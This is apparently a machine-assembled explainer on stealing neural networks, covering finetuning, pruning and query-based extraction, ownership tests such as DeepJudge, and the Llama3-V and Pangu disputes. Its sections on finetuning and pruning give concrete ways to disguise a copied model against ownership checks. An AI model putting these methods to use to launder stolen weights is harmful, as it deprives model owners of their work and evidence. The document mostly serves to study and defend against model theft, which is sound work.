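# Two ways to steal a neural network: pruning and finetuning a copied model, and extracting one through its prediction API

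## What it means to steal a neural network, and what each thief is assumed to have

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training tunes them until the function gives good answers on a collection of examples. Stealing a neural network means obtaining a working copy of a trained one without the owner's permission. There are two main ways to do this. A thief who has the parameters can duplicate them, remove some (pruning), train the rest a little further (finetuning) and pass the result off as a separate product. The other way requires only the ability to send inputs and read outputs, which any customer of an online prediction service has. The thief may be able to collect enough answers to train a new network that behaves much like the original, which researchers call model extraction or model stealing. The network under attack is the victim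 model, its owner is the victim, and the network the thief ends up with is the copy.

People steal neural networks mostly to avoid the cost of building them. *Copy, Right?* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimate of $1.6 million for training BERT, an early language model, on 15 gigabytes of text. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) notes that searching for a good design and good training settings often costs more than the final training run, and that training data is also expensive to collect.

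### A classifier, its probability vector and its decision boundary

Most of the research concerns classifiers, networks that sort inputs into a fixed list of classes. For example, a classifier might sort small colour photographs into cats, dogs and foxes. The network receives a photograph of 32 by 32 pixels as 3,072 numbers, one for each pixel in each of three colours. The numbers pass through a series of layers. Each layer takes the list of numbers $a$ from the layer before it and computes $g(Aa + B)$, where $A$ is a table of weights, $B$ is a list of offsets (biases), and $g$ is a fixed non-linear function, very often one that replaces negative numbers with zero (the ReLU). The entries of every $A$ and $B$ are the network's parameters. The number, size and kind of layers make up its architecture.

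The last layer produces one raw score per class. A function called softmax turns the scores $s_1, s_2, s_3$ into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + e^{s_3}}$$

Suppose a photograph gets the scores 2 for cat, 1 for dog and 0 for fox. The exponentials are 7.39, 2.72 and 1.00, which sum to 11.11. Dividing each by the sum gives the probability vector (0.67, 0.24, 0.09). The label is the class with the highest probability, here "cat". A service may return the whole vector or only the label. A thief learns more from the vector, which also shows how far the probability of cat exceeds the others and that dog is more probable than fox.

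If we change the photograph gradually so that the cat turns into a dog, the first probability falls and the second rises. At some point the vector is (0.48, 0.48, 0.04), and the next small change flips the label. All the inputs at which the label flips from one class to another form the decision boundary, a surface in the 3,072-dimensional space of possible photographs. Two networks can give the same label to nearly every ordinary photograph and have their boundaries in different places. Much of the work on recognising copies relies on these differences. In *Fingerprinting Deep Neural Networks for Ownership Protection*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) start from the observation that boundaries differ markedly even between models trained on the same dataset.

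They differ because training involves chance. Training starts from random parameters. Each step takes a random batch of labelled examples and measures the network's loss, or how badly it does on them, usually as the negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the true class (0.41 for the cat above). The step then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. A different random start or order of examples leads to different parameters and a somewhat different boundary. Finetuning continues this procedure from already trained parameters, so a finetuned network normally begins very close to its source.

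### The thief's two aims

Chen and colleagues built DeepJudge, a set of tests for deciding whether a suspect network is a copy. As part of this defensive work, they describe a thief who wants the copy to match the victim model's behaviour and not be easily recognised as a copy.

The two aims conflict. An exact copy of the parameters fully achieves the first but fails the second as soon as anyone compares the files. A network that the thief designs and trains independently, on data they have gathered and labelled themselves, is not a copy, but it requires the money and labour that the theft was meant to save. Chen and colleagues identify three threats between these extremes.

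In **model finetuning**, the thief knows the victim model's full architecture and parameters, and has a small dataset on which to train it further. For example, an owner might publish a model for academic use only, and a company might finetune it into a commercial product. An insider who steals the model file is in the same position as that company.

In **model pruning**, the thief has the same full knowledge of the architecture and parameters. The thief removes part of the network with some pruning method, then finetunes the rest on a small dataset.

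In **model extraction**, the thief can only query the victim model and read its predictions, which Chen and colleagues assume are full probability vectors. The thief may know the architecture but has neither the parameters nor the training data. The thief sends the victim model a set of inputs, called auxiliary samples, and records the prediction for each. These pairs form a labelled dataset, the transfer set, on which the thief trains the copy. The auxiliary samples can come from a public dataset, or the thief can synthesise them with a strategy that adapts to earlier predictions.

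| | Finetuning | Pruning | Extraction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access to the victim model | Architecture and all parameters | Architecture and all parameters | Probability vectors in reply to queries; perhaps the architecture |
| Data | A small dataset for the task | A small dataset for the task | Auxiliary samples, public or synthetic; none of the victim's training data |
| Computation | Further training on the small dataset | Removal of parameters, then further training | Many queries, then the training of a whole network |
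| Traces left with the owner | None from the modification itself; a break-in or download may leave some | As for finetuning | Every query passes through the owner's service |
| Starting point of the copy | The victim's parameters | The victim's parameters, with some removed | Usually random parameters, sometimes a public pre-trained network |

The bottom two rows matter most for whether the owner discovers the theft. A thief with the file works offline, so the owner has no evidence until the copy appears somewhere, but that copy is derived directly from the victim's parameters. An extraction thief inherits no parameters but has to send queries to the provider. *A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how providers can log these queries, limit their rate and look for odd patterns. The records can be detailed. For example, Anthropic's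 *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three rival laboratories of drawing more than 16 million exchanges out of the company's Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. A careful extraction thief therefore has a query budget, set by price and the risk of detection.

### Where the definitions are loose

Not everyone counts copying a model's file as stealing the model. Oliynyk, Mayer and Rauber (2023), in *I Know What You Trained Last Summer*, define white-box access as knowledge of the architecture and parameters, and black-box access as access to outputs alone. They say an attacker with white-box access has no reason to steal the model, because they already know it. That is right if theft means learning a secret, but Chen and colleagues mean something closer to copyright infringement. A company that downloads a research-only model does wrong when it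 sells the model under another name, even though it was allowed to learn everything it learned. *Informationally Compressive Anonymization* (2026) uses "direct model theft" for taking the stored file and "extraction" for rebuilding the model from queries.

The US standards institute, NIST (2025), uses "white-box" more strictly, for attackers who know the training data as well as the model. It counts an attacker who has the parameters but not the data as "gray-box". Chen and colleagues' finetuning thief could therefore be gray-box, because they assume it has only the model and a small dataset, and they don't specify how that dataset relates to the victim's training data.

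Recent work on ownership is more explicit about what the thief has. *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) assumes the thief has the architecture, the parameters and enough computing power to finetune, but not the original training data. *Membership is Ownership* (2026), which covers image-generating diffusion models, assumes the thief got the parameters through an insider or by reverse engineering. This thief may also have similar data, but none of the private records that the owner keeps as evidence. Yang and colleagues list finetuning, pruning, adversarial training (training on inputs perturbed to cause errors) and distillation (training a new network to reproduce the stolen one's behaviour) as the common ways to disguise a stolen model, and add that thieves may combine them, for instance by pruning and then finetuning. The 2021 description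 of the white-box thief therefore still holds, with a few more methods added.

The extraction threat model also makes two assumptions that favour the thief, and a copy made with less help could well be worse. First, Chen and colleagues assume that the service returns the full probability vector. Jagielski and colleagues list five levels of output a service might return: the top label alone, the top label with its probability, the top few classes with theirs, the full vector, and the raw scores before softmax. Second, the thief in Chen and colleagues' experiments knows the architecture and trains a copy of the same design, although their definition says only that the thief "may be aware" of it. Oliynyk, Mayer and colleagues (2025), in *I Stolenly Swear That I Am Up to (No) Good*, reviewed 47 papers on extracting image classifiers and concluded that a comparison of two attacks means little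 unless both assume the same knowledge of data, outputs and architecture. The largest group of papers that shared these assumptions had at most 11 members.

### Accuracy, fidelity and functional equivalence

How good a copy is depends on what one compares it with. Write $f$ for the victim model, $\hat f$ for the copy, and $x_1, \dots, x_N$ for test inputs with true classes $y_1, \dots, y_N$. Accuracy is the share of test inputs on which the copy is right. Fidelity is the share on which the copy and the victim model give the same label, right or wrong:

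$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = y_i\big], \qquad \text{fidelity} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbb{1}\big[\hat f(x_i) = f(x_i)\big]$$

The symbol $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Ten photographs are enough to show how the two measures can differ.

| Photograph | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | Accuracy | Fidelity |
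|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True class | cat | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | fox | fox | fox | | |
| Victim model | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | dog | dog | fox | fox | dog | 8/10 | |
| Copy A | fox | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | cat | fox | fox | fox | 8/10 | 6/10 |
| Copy B | cat | cat | cat | dog | dog | fox | dog | fox | fox | dog | 7/10 | 9/10 |

Copy A is as accurate as the victim model, but its two mistakes are on different photographs, so the two networks disagree on four. Copy B is less accurate, but it repeats both of the victim's mistakes and disagrees with it on only one photograph. A copy that got all ten photographs right would have a fidelity of only 8/10. Jagielski and colleagues point out that accuracy and fidelity conflict whenever the victim model is imperfect, because a faithful copy has to reproduce errors that an accurate copy should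 correct.

There are limits to how far the measures can separate. If the victim model is right on a share $a$ of the inputs and the copy on a share $b$, both are right, and so agree, on at least $a + b - 1$ of them. They must also disagree on at least $|a - b|$. Hence

$$a + b - 1 \;\le\; \text{fidelity} \;\le\; 1 - |a - b|$$

Copy A's fidelity is at its floor (0.8 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.6), and copy B's is at its ceiling (1 − 0.1 = 0.9). When both networks are very accurate, the floor is high, so fidelity on ordinary test data is weak evidence of whether one came from the other.

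Whether a thief needs accuracy or fidelity depends on the plan. Someone who wants a free substitute for a paid service needs accuracy, and would welcome a copy more accurate than the original. Jagielski and colleagues contrast this with reconnaissance, in which the attacker uses the copy to prepare a further attack on the victim model, such as finding inputs that fool it. That attacker needs fidelity, because a weakness found in the copy is useful only if the victim model shares it. Fidelity also affects the thief's second aim, because a copy that repeats the victim model's unusual mistakes contains evidence that it was stolen.

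Functional equivalence is the strictest standard. It requires the copy to give the same output as the victim model on every possible input, including images of random noise. Agreement on a finite test set cannot establish this, because a copy that matched the victim on all ten photographs, for a fidelity of 1, might still differ on an eleventh. Jagielski and colleagues prove that deciding whether two networks are functionally equivalent is NP-hard in general, even when both sets of parameters are known, which means that no known efficient method works in every case.

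Two networks can also be functionally equivalent without having equal parameters. In a ReLU network, one can double the weights and bias that feed a neuron and halve the weights that lead out of it without changing any output. Reordering the neurons within a layer also leaves the outputs unchanged. A thief who holds the file can therefore change the numbers in it without changing what the network does. That would defeat a naive comparison of files, but comparing the two networks' behaviour would still reveal the copy. For the same reason, an extraction thief can never identify the victim's exact parameters from queries, only a family of networks that all behave identically. Even that may be infeasible in the worst case. Jagielski and colleagues construct two-layer networks with $3k$ neurons that take on the order of $p^k$ queries to extract, where $p$ is the number of values one input feature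 can have. With 256 brightness levels and 30 neurons, that is already $2^{80}$. Networks trained for real tasks need not be this hard to extract, and the same paper presents a practical attack on small two-layer ones.

Measured fidelity also depends heavily on the inputs used to test it. Jagielski and colleagues repeatedly trained networks on the same labelled data from Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing pictures, and varied only the random choices in training. The networks agreed on 93.4% of ordinary test pictures, 67.1% of pictures altered to cause errors, and 60.2% of pictures made of random pixels. This disagreement came from chance in training, which also limits how closely an extraction thief can match the original by training a copy from scratch. *SoK* (2026), a review of attacks that exploit explanations of a model's outputs, therefore favours testing any claim to have recovered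 a model's function on points drawn evenly from the whole input space, in addition to the usual test data.

### The test bed of Chen and colleagues

Chen and colleagues ran finetuning, pruning and extraction against the same victim models, which makes their experiments useful for comparing the three attacks. They trained one victim architecture on each of four datasets.

| Dataset | Content | Training / test examples | Victim architecture | Parameters | Victim's accuracy |
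|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Handwritten digits, 28 × 28 pixels, 10 classes | 60,000 / 10,000 | LeNet-5 | 107,800 | 98.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | Colour photographs, 32 × 32 pixels, 10 classes | 50,000 / 10,000 | ResNet-20 | 274,400 | 84.8% |
| ImageNet subset | Photographs, 224 × 224 pixels, 100 classes | 120,000 / 30,000 | VGG-16 | 33.65 million | 74.4% |
| SpeechCommands | Recordings of 10 spoken words | about 40,000 / 4,000 | LSTM(128) | 132,400 | 94.9% |

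The three image networks are convolutional, meaning they apply the same small filters across the whole picture. The speech network is recurrent and processes a recording step by step, as a sequence of sound spectra. Chen and colleagues used a random 100 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes, so the 74.4% is not comparable with published ImageNet scores. They tested finetuning and pruning on all four datasets but report extraction results only for the three other than ImageNet.

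Chen and colleagues split each training set in half and trained the victim model on one half, which left the CIFAR-10 victim with 25,000 photographs. To show that a test detects copying, they also needed controls, networks that do the same job but are not copies. They trained two kinds, both with the victim's architecture and training procedure. Neg-1 networks were trained on the same half of the data as the victim but started from different random parameters, while Neg-2 networks were trained on the other half. Chen and colleagues repeated the independent training 12 times for each kind and each finetuning or pruning attack six times, and they report averages.

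The controls were about as accurate as the victims. On CIFAR-10 the Neg-1 networks averaged 84.2% and the Neg-2 networks 84.9%, against the victim's 84.8%; on MNIST they averaged 98.4% and 98.3%, against 98.5%. Equal accuracy is therefore not evidence of theft. On MNIST, neither is high fidelity, because by the inequality above, a control that is right on 98.4% of the test digits must agree with the victim on at least 96.9% of them, even though it was not copied from the victim. On CIFAR-10 the minimum agreement for a control at 84.9% is only 69.7%, which leaves more room for a real difference to show. This is one reason ownership tests, including DeepJudge, use inputs specially constructed to probe the decision boundary or the network's inner layers.

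The datasets are typical of the field. In the 2025 review of 47 extraction papers, 38 trained victim models on CIFAR-10 and 21 on MNIST. But the victims here are small by today's standards, and some were small even in 2021. Three of the four have fewer than 300,000 parameters. Two years earlier, Jagielski and colleagues had attacked an image classifier with 193 million parameters, trained on a billion pictures. Their CIFAR-10 victim, trained on the full 50,000 photographs, reached 95.75% accuracy. A victim with 84.8% accuracy misclassifies about one test photograph in seven, so a copy of it can gain or lose several points of accuracy for reasons that would hardly arise with a stronger network.

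## Finetuning a copied network

A thief needs a network's parameters to finetune it, and often the owner has already provided them, as in the academic-only release that Chen and colleagues describe. *EditMark* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which presents a method for watermarking language models, adds the example of a customer who buys a model and then resells it or runs it as an unauthorised online service. In both cases, the thief holds the file lawfully but breaks the terms on its use.

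Other routes are crimes from the start. Hogan Lovells' *Picking AI's brain*, a law firm's briefing on the theft of model weights, lists bribes, extortion, insiders, compromised suppliers and physical access through discarded hardware. Leaks fall somewhere in between. An owner may share a model with a chosen group of researchers, one of whom passes it on, as happened with Meta's LLaMA language model in 2023. PromptRiskDB's *Model weight leak* notes that a larger group makes a leak more likely and its source harder to find.

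A model that runs on a customer's device has to be stored there. *MiniCPM-V* (2024) presents models that answer questions about images and are small enough to run on phones. One of them, MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, has 8.5 billion parameters, which take up 17 gigabytes at two bytes each, or about 4 gigabytes at half a byte each. Encryption can make the model file harder to read, but the processor needs the unencrypted parameters to compute an answer, so they must exist somewhere on the device.

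### Llama3-V and MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5

That phone-sized model was the subject of a public dispute in 2024. On 29 May a team from Stanford University announced Llama3-V, another model that takes images as well as text. According to Global Times, the team claimed that it performed comparably to OpenAI's GPT-4V and cost less than $500 to train. A cost that low is plausible only if nearly all the parameters were already trained. Reusing trained parameters is acceptable in itself, since developers routinely build on open models and credit them.

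A user of Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, then accused the team of taking its work from MiniCPM-Llama3-V 2.5, which Tsinghua University and the company ModelBest had developed. In a post titled *llama3-V project is stealing a lot of academic work*, the user, pzc163, wrote that the two projects had exactly the same model structure and code. The user also wrote that the team had deleted an earlier query and hidden its model's page.

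Identical code does not prove that anyone copied parameters, because a developer can download code and train a new network with it. Liu Zhiyuan, a Tsinghua professor and ModelBest's chief scientist, offers stronger evidence in Shine's *Stanford AI team apologizes for plagiarizing Chinese university's model*. He says that Llama3-V could read the Tsinghua bamboo slips, a collection of ancient texts, and made the same errors as his team's model, MiniCPM. His team had scanned and annotated the slips itself and never published the data. If he is right, the ability must have come from MiniCPM's parameters or its answers.

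Two of the three developers, both Stanford undergraduates, apologised on 3 June and admitted that "our architecture is very similar", according to South China Morning Post's *Stanford University team apologises over claims they copied Chinese project AI model*. They said the third developer, whom they had been unable to reach, had written the code, and that they had promoted the model without knowing of the earlier work. They conceded the resemblance and the missing credit but did not explain how the resemblance arose. The evidence about the bamboo slips comes from the victim's side, and Times Higher Education's *Chinese media turns Stanford AI plagiarism into 'propaganda'* (2024) describes how Chinese state media used the affair to disparage American research. Even so, shared errors on unpublished data are hard to explain by chance.

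### Pangu Pro MoE and Qwen2.5

In July 2025 Huawei faced a similar accusation over Pangu Pro MoE, a language model with 72 billion parameters, and denied it outright. The model is a mixture of experts, so parts of its layers exist in many parallel versions (experts), and only a few of these process each piece of text. *Intrinsic Fingerprint of LLMs* (Yoon, Chun and colleagues, 2025), published under the name HonestAGI, alleged that Huawei had made the model from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-14B by "upcycling", which means copying parameters from a smaller, ordinary model into the experts of a larger one and then training the larger model further.

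The evidence is a statistical comparison of the two models' weights. Each layer of these models contains four tables of weights, called query, key, value and output, that control how the model relates words to one another. Yoon and colleagues calculated the standard deviation of each table's entries in every layer, giving four curves per model. They rescaled every curve to mean 0 and standard deviation 1, then correlated each one with the other model's matching curve. The correlations were 0.867, 0.928, 0.939 and 0.973, averaging 0.927. Most other pairs of models fell between 0.3 and 0.7. As a check, they compared Meta's Llama-3.1-70B with a version that NVIDIA had openly finetuned from it, and the curves were almost identical.

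The correlation is a reason to look further, but it is far from proof. After the rescaling, only the shape of each curve affects the correlation. Standard deviations of 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04 in one model and 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20 in another correlate perfectly, even if the models share no parameters. Yoon and colleagues also found correlations as high as 0.9 between different models of the Qwen family, not far below the figure for Pangu.

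Later tests of the method gave conflicting results. Zhang and Goldstein (2025), in *Matrix-Driven Identification and Reconstruction of LLM Weight Homology*, measured its accuracy at 99.6% on a benchmark of language models. However, they note that the benchmark lacks models enlarged from smaller ones, the kind of model the accusation concerns. *Who Built This Model?* (2026) reports that the method gives high scores even to models of independent origin.

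Huawei's Noah's Ark Lab answered within a day that its model was "not based on incremental training of other manufacturers' models", in a statement quoted in Reuters' *Huawei's AI lab denies that one of its Pangu models copied Alibaba's* (2025). zhangxinyue (2025) reports that the accusers had also pointed to a copyright notice of Alibaba's Qwen team in Huawei's released code. Huawei replied that it had used open-source components and licensed and marked them properly, according to The Decoder's *Huawei pushes back on AI model plagiarism claims*. The same article reports that the accusers' analysis has disappeared from GitHub.

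The notice is evidence only of shared code. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025), a study of how models on Hugging Face descend from one another, counts a model as derived if it inherits another model's weights, but not if it only uses the same architecture or code. Huawei also claims in its documentation to have trained on 13 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). A company that really trained for that long would have had less motive to copy, because copying would have saved it much less than it usually saves a thief. Yoon and colleagues interpret the same figure as a sign of how well the inherited pattern survives.

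### What one finetuning step does

Training from scratch and finetuning use the same update:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)$$

Here $\theta_t$ is the list of all parameters after $t$ steps, and $L$ is the loss on the current batch of examples. The gradient $\nabla L$ gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. The learning rate $\eta$ is a small number that sets the step size. The thief's finetuning differs from training from scratch only in $\theta_0$, which is the victim's parameters instead of random numbers.

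The cat photograph from the first section shows why the starting point matters so much. With softmax and the usual logarithmic loss, the gradient for each raw score is the class's probability minus its target, which is 1 for the true class and 0 for the rest. The probabilities (0.67, 0.24, 0.09) give gradients of −0.33, 0.24 and 0.09. If a weight in the last layer multiplies an incoming value of 2 and feeds the dog score, its gradient is 0.24 × 2 = 0.48. At a learning rate of 0.01, the step lowers that weight by only about 0.005.

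An untrained network would give each class a probability near one third. Its gradient for the cat score would be −0.67, twice as large, and it would make errors of this size on almost every photograph. A good victim model already classifies most photographs correctly and with confidence. If it gives "cat" a probability of 0.99, the gradient for that score is only −0.01, and training on the photograph barely changes the parameters.

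Finetuning a copied network takes only a small dataset and little computation. Most of the data and computation used to train an image network goes into layers that turn pixels into useful features, such as edges, textures and shapes, and the thief gets those layers with the file. The copied network already works, so finetuning only has to change it without ruining it. Finetuning can be quick even for language models. Li and colleagues report that finetuning a 32-bit watermark into one took an average of 6,875 seconds, just under two hours. The owner does this to protect the model, but a thief would use the same operation.

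Training for many passes over the small dataset also risks overfitting, in which the network fits the peculiarities of those few examples and gets worse on new inputs.

### Three variants and their accuracy

Chen and colleagues tested three ways to finetune a stolen network. The mildest changes only the last layer. In their speech network, that layer turns 64 numbers into 10 class scores, so the thief adjusts 640 weights and 10 biases, about half a percent of the network's 132,400 parameters. The network still extracts the same features from a recording but combines them into class scores differently.

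In the next variant, the thief finetunes all layers, so every parameter can move away from its stolen value. In the most drastic variant, the thief replaces the last layer's parameters with random numbers and then trains all layers. Before training, this copy does no better than guessing, which is right 10% of the time with 10 classes and 1% of the time with 100. The earlier layers still contain the stolen features, but the new last layer has to learn how to use them.

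For the image datasets, Chen and colleagues also randomly rotated and shifted the thief's pictures by small amounts, which gets more training examples out of a small dataset. The table gives each variant's average accuracy and standard deviation.

| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet subset | SpeechCommands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Victim model | 98.5% | 84.8% | 74.4% | 94.9% |
| Last layer finetuned | 98.8 ± 0.0% | 82.1 ± 0.1% | 73.2 ± 0.4% | 95.2 ± 0.1% |
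| All layers finetuned | 98.7 ± 0.1% | 79.9 ± 1.4% | 70.8 ± 0.9% | 95.8 ± 0.3% |
| Last layer re-initialised, all layers trained | 98.4 ± 0.2% | 79.4 ± 0.8% | 53.3 ± 0.8% | 94.3 ± 0.3% |

An unaltered copy would be exactly as accurate as the victim model, so any loss of accuracy in the table comes from changing the network. For the digits and the spoken words, re-initialising the last layer lowered accuracy by only 0.1 and 0.6 percentage points, and ordinary finetuning raised it slightly, perhaps because the copies learned something new from the thief's examples.

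The results were different on the two harder tasks. On CIFAR-10, the copies lost 2.7 points when only the last layer was finetuned and 4.9 when all layers were. On the ImageNet subset, they lost 1.2 and 3.6 points, respectively. The larger losses from finetuning all layers are consistent with overfitting.

Re-initialising the last layer lowered the accuracy of CIFAR-10 copies by only another half a point. On ImageNet, accuracy fell to 53.3%, which is 21.1 points below the victim model and 17.5 points below the copy with all layers finetuned.

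The number of classes probably explains much of this. The new last layer has to learn 100 classes instead of 10, with less data for each. Even the victim model had only about 600 training pictures per class, against 2,500 on CIFAR-10, and the thief's dataset is meant to be small. The new layer also starts out random, and until it has learned something, the gradients it passes back to the earlier layers are largely misleading and can spoil the good features the thief stole. A thief could freeze the earlier layers until the new one works, and might keep more of the accuracy. Chen and colleagues did not test that order, so the 53.3% may overstate how much accuracy a thief has to lose by using this disguise.

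The thief can also try to disguise the copy by training more aggressively, but when Chen and colleagues raised the learning rate on CIFAR-10 to four times its default, accuracy dropped by about 20%. Their tests still recognised the copies from all three variants, although re-initialised copies were the hardest to recognise.

Adding random noise is a cruder disguise that needs no training data. Zhang and Goldstein tried it on Llama-3.2-3B's embedding table, which turns each token into a list of numbers. The unaltered model scored 54.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam with four options per question. With noise 0.3 times the typical size of the table's entries, it scored 51.3%. With noise as large as the entries, it scored 26.0%, about the same as guessing. A thief can add a little noise, but the model stops working long before the table loses all resemblance to the original.

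### Moving a stolen network to another task

A thief might want to use the copied network for a different task. Chen and colleagues took their CIFAR-10 victim, which classifies photographs of animals and vehicles, and replaced its last layer with a new one that had five outputs. They then finetuned all layers on five-class data from SVHN, a collection of photographs of house numbers. The new network recognised the digits with 93.3% accuracy. This is transfer learning, a standard and usually legitimate technique. It works because detecting edges, corners and patches of colour helps with recognising digits as well as cats.

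The transferred network is good at its new task, with 93.3% accuracy, but it is unclear how much of its skill came from the victim model. Chen and colleagues give no accuracy for a network trained from scratch on the same house numbers.

It is also hard to say whether the result is a copy. The thief in the threat model wants to match the victim model's behaviour, and this network does not. It never answers "cat" or "truck", so its accuracy on the victim's task is meaningless, and fidelity is undefined because the two networks have different classes. It does not compete with a service that sorts animals and vehicles. Yet most of its parameters began as the victim's, and its inner layers still respond far more like the victim's than an independent network's do. *Economies of Open Intelligence* counts any model that inherited weights as derived, which plainly includes this one.

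Chen and colleagues similarly treat any model built from the victim model, rather than trained independently, as copied to some degree. They concede that it is hard to say what degree should count as "real copying". A thief could keep adding layers, training data and tasks, and no single step would obviously turn the copy into an original.

A definition based only on parameters can also be too broad. Zhang and Goldstein treat two models as related if they started from the same random numbers, even if nobody copied a trained model. To test this, they trained four language models of 291 million parameters, using two random starts and two datasets. Models with the same start had clearly matching embedding tables, while models with different starts did not, even if they had learned from the same data. Two honest developers who used the same public random seed could therefore produce models that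 look related. Parameters can show that two models share an origin, but the accuser also has to show that this origin was the victim's trained network.

### Low-rank finetuning of language models

Finetuning all the parameters of a language model takes a lot of memory. Adam, a common training method, stores two running averages for every parameter it trains. If the parameter and its gradient take two bytes each and each average takes four, the total is 12 bytes per parameter, or 102 gigabytes for a model with 8.5 billion parameters. The intermediate results of each pass through the network take additional memory.

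Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, avoids most of this. The thief freezes a table of weights $W$, with $d$ rows and $d$ columns, and trains a correction to it that is the product of two thin tables:

$$W' = W + BA$$

$B$ has $d$ rows and $r$ columns, $A$ has $r$ rows and $d$ columns, and $r$ (the rank) is a small number such as 8. $B$ usually starts at zero, so the copy initially behaves exactly like the victim model. The full table has $d^2$ entries, while $B$ and $A$ together have $2dr$, which is a fraction $2r/d$ of the full table. In Llama-3.2-3B, where $d$ is 3,072, a square table has 9.4 million entries. At rank 8, the thief trains 49,152 numbers instead, or about 0.5% as many.

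If the same share holds for the 8.5-billion-parameter model, the gradients and running averages shrink to less than half a gigabyte. The frozen parameters still take up 17 gigabytes. Each example still has to pass through the whole network, so LoRA saves much more memory than computation. When training ends, the thief can add $BA$ to $W$ and save a file of the same shape and size as the victim's, with no separate LoRA matrices.

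LoRA restricts the directions in which a table can change, but not how far, because the entries of $A$ and $B$ can grow. In practice, language models tend to stay close to their source however their developers finetune them. *Who Built This Model?* compares members of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family with versions trained to follow instructions, match human preferences or earn rewards. Two measures of weight similarity that are near zero for unrelated models were between 0.996 and 1.000 for every pair, so this kind of finetuning does little to disguise a stolen copy. LoRA also leaves a further trace. Unless the thief rearranges the network as well, the difference between the original table and the altered one has rank at most 8, apart from rounding.

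Replacing a whole part of the model does not necessarily break the link either. Zhang and Goldstein replaced the embedding table of Qwen2.5-0.5B, which has 896 numbers per token, with a table of zeros for a different vocabulary. They kept all the other weights and trained the model on 12 billion tokens of text. After 1.6 billion tokens, their method matched 110 of the 896 positions in the new table to the same positions in the old one, too few to be significant. It matched 828 after 3.3 billion and all 896 after 4.8 billion. The layers they had kept still needed each kind of information in its old position, so training put it back there.

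## Pruning a copied network and restoring its accuracy

Besides training a stolen network further, a thief can delete part of it. Chen and colleagues tested magnitude pruning, the simplest method, which removes the parameters with the smallest absolute values. The attack has three steps:

1. Rank the network's weights by absolute value.
2. Set the smallest $r$% to zero, where $r$ is the pruning rate. A mask $m$ records the choice, with a 0 for each deleted weight and a 1 for each survivor.
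3. Finetune the survivors on a small dataset, and apply the mask again after every update so that the deleted weights stay at zero.

In symbols, with $\odot$ for multiplication entry by entry:

$$\theta_0 = m \odot \theta_{\text{victim}}, \qquad \theta_{t+1} = m \odot \big(\theta_t - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta_t)\big)$$

A single neuron with five weights is enough to follow the arithmetic. Let the weights be (0.9, −0.05, 0.3, −0.6, 0.02) and the input (1, 2, 1, 1, 10). Leaving out the bias and the non-linear function, the output is

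$$0.9 - 0.1 + 0.3 - 0.6 + 0.2 = 0.7$$

At $r = 40\%$ the thief deletes two of the five weights. The smallest in magnitude are 0.02 and −0.05, so the mask is (1, 0, 1, 1, 0) and the output falls to 0.9 + 0.3 − 0.6 = 0.6. To restore the old output of 0.7, the thief uses the squared error $\tfrac12(y - 0.7)^2$ as the loss. The gradient for each weight is the error, −0.1, times that weight's input. The three remaining weights all have an input of 1, so a step with learning rate 1/3 adds 0.033 to each. The weights become (0.933, 0, 0.333, −0.567, 0), and the output is 0.7 again.

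Without the mask, the step would have undone the pruning. The fifth weight has an input of 10, so it would have grown from zero to 0.333, far above its original value.

The repair is also exact only for the input that the thief used. For the input (1, 1, 1, 1, 1), the original neuron gives 0.57, the pruned one 0.60 and the repaired one 0.70. Finetuning on one example made the neuron worse on another, so the thief needs at least a small dataset that resembles the inputs the copy will receive.

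### Why trained networks tolerate pruning

The usual explanation is that networks have many more parameters than their task requires, as *Lost in Pruning* (2021) notes. Several neurons may detect nearly the same pattern, so if pruning removes one, finetuning can strengthen the others. Small weights also tend to contribute little, and their contributions partly cancel. In the example, deleting the two weights changed the output by −0.2 and +0.1, for a net change of −0.1. In a classifier, an error that small may not change the label. If the cat score is 2 and the dog score is 1, an error of 0.1 in the cat score still leaves "cat" as the label.

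In *Rethinking the Value of Network Pruning*, Liu, Sun and colleagues (2018) removed 80% of the convolutional weights of VGG-19, an image classifier, and finetuned the rest on CIFAR-10. Its accuracy was 93.5% both before pruning and after finetuning. But how much a network can lose without becoming less accurate depends on the network and the task. When they removed 95% of PreResNet-110's weights, its accuracy on the 100 classes of CIFAR-100 fell from 77.0% to 68.6%.

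Some layers also have more spare capacity than others. When Liu and colleagues used an algorithm to choose which 60% of VGG-16's channels to remove, it kept all 128 channels in the fourth layer and only about 48 of 512 in the eleventh. A thief who ranks weights across the whole network can exploit this unevenness better than one who removes the same share from every layer.

### Single weights or whole neurons

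Deleting individual weights is called unstructured pruning, because the zeros fall wherever the small weights were. Every table of weights keeps its shape, and ordinary hardware takes as long to multiply by zero as by any other number, so the model runs no faster. The thief can save storage by recording only the remaining weights and their positions. With half the weights deleted, a model of 8 billion parameters at two bytes each shrinks from 16 gigabytes to about 9, if one extra bit per original weight marks whether it was kept.

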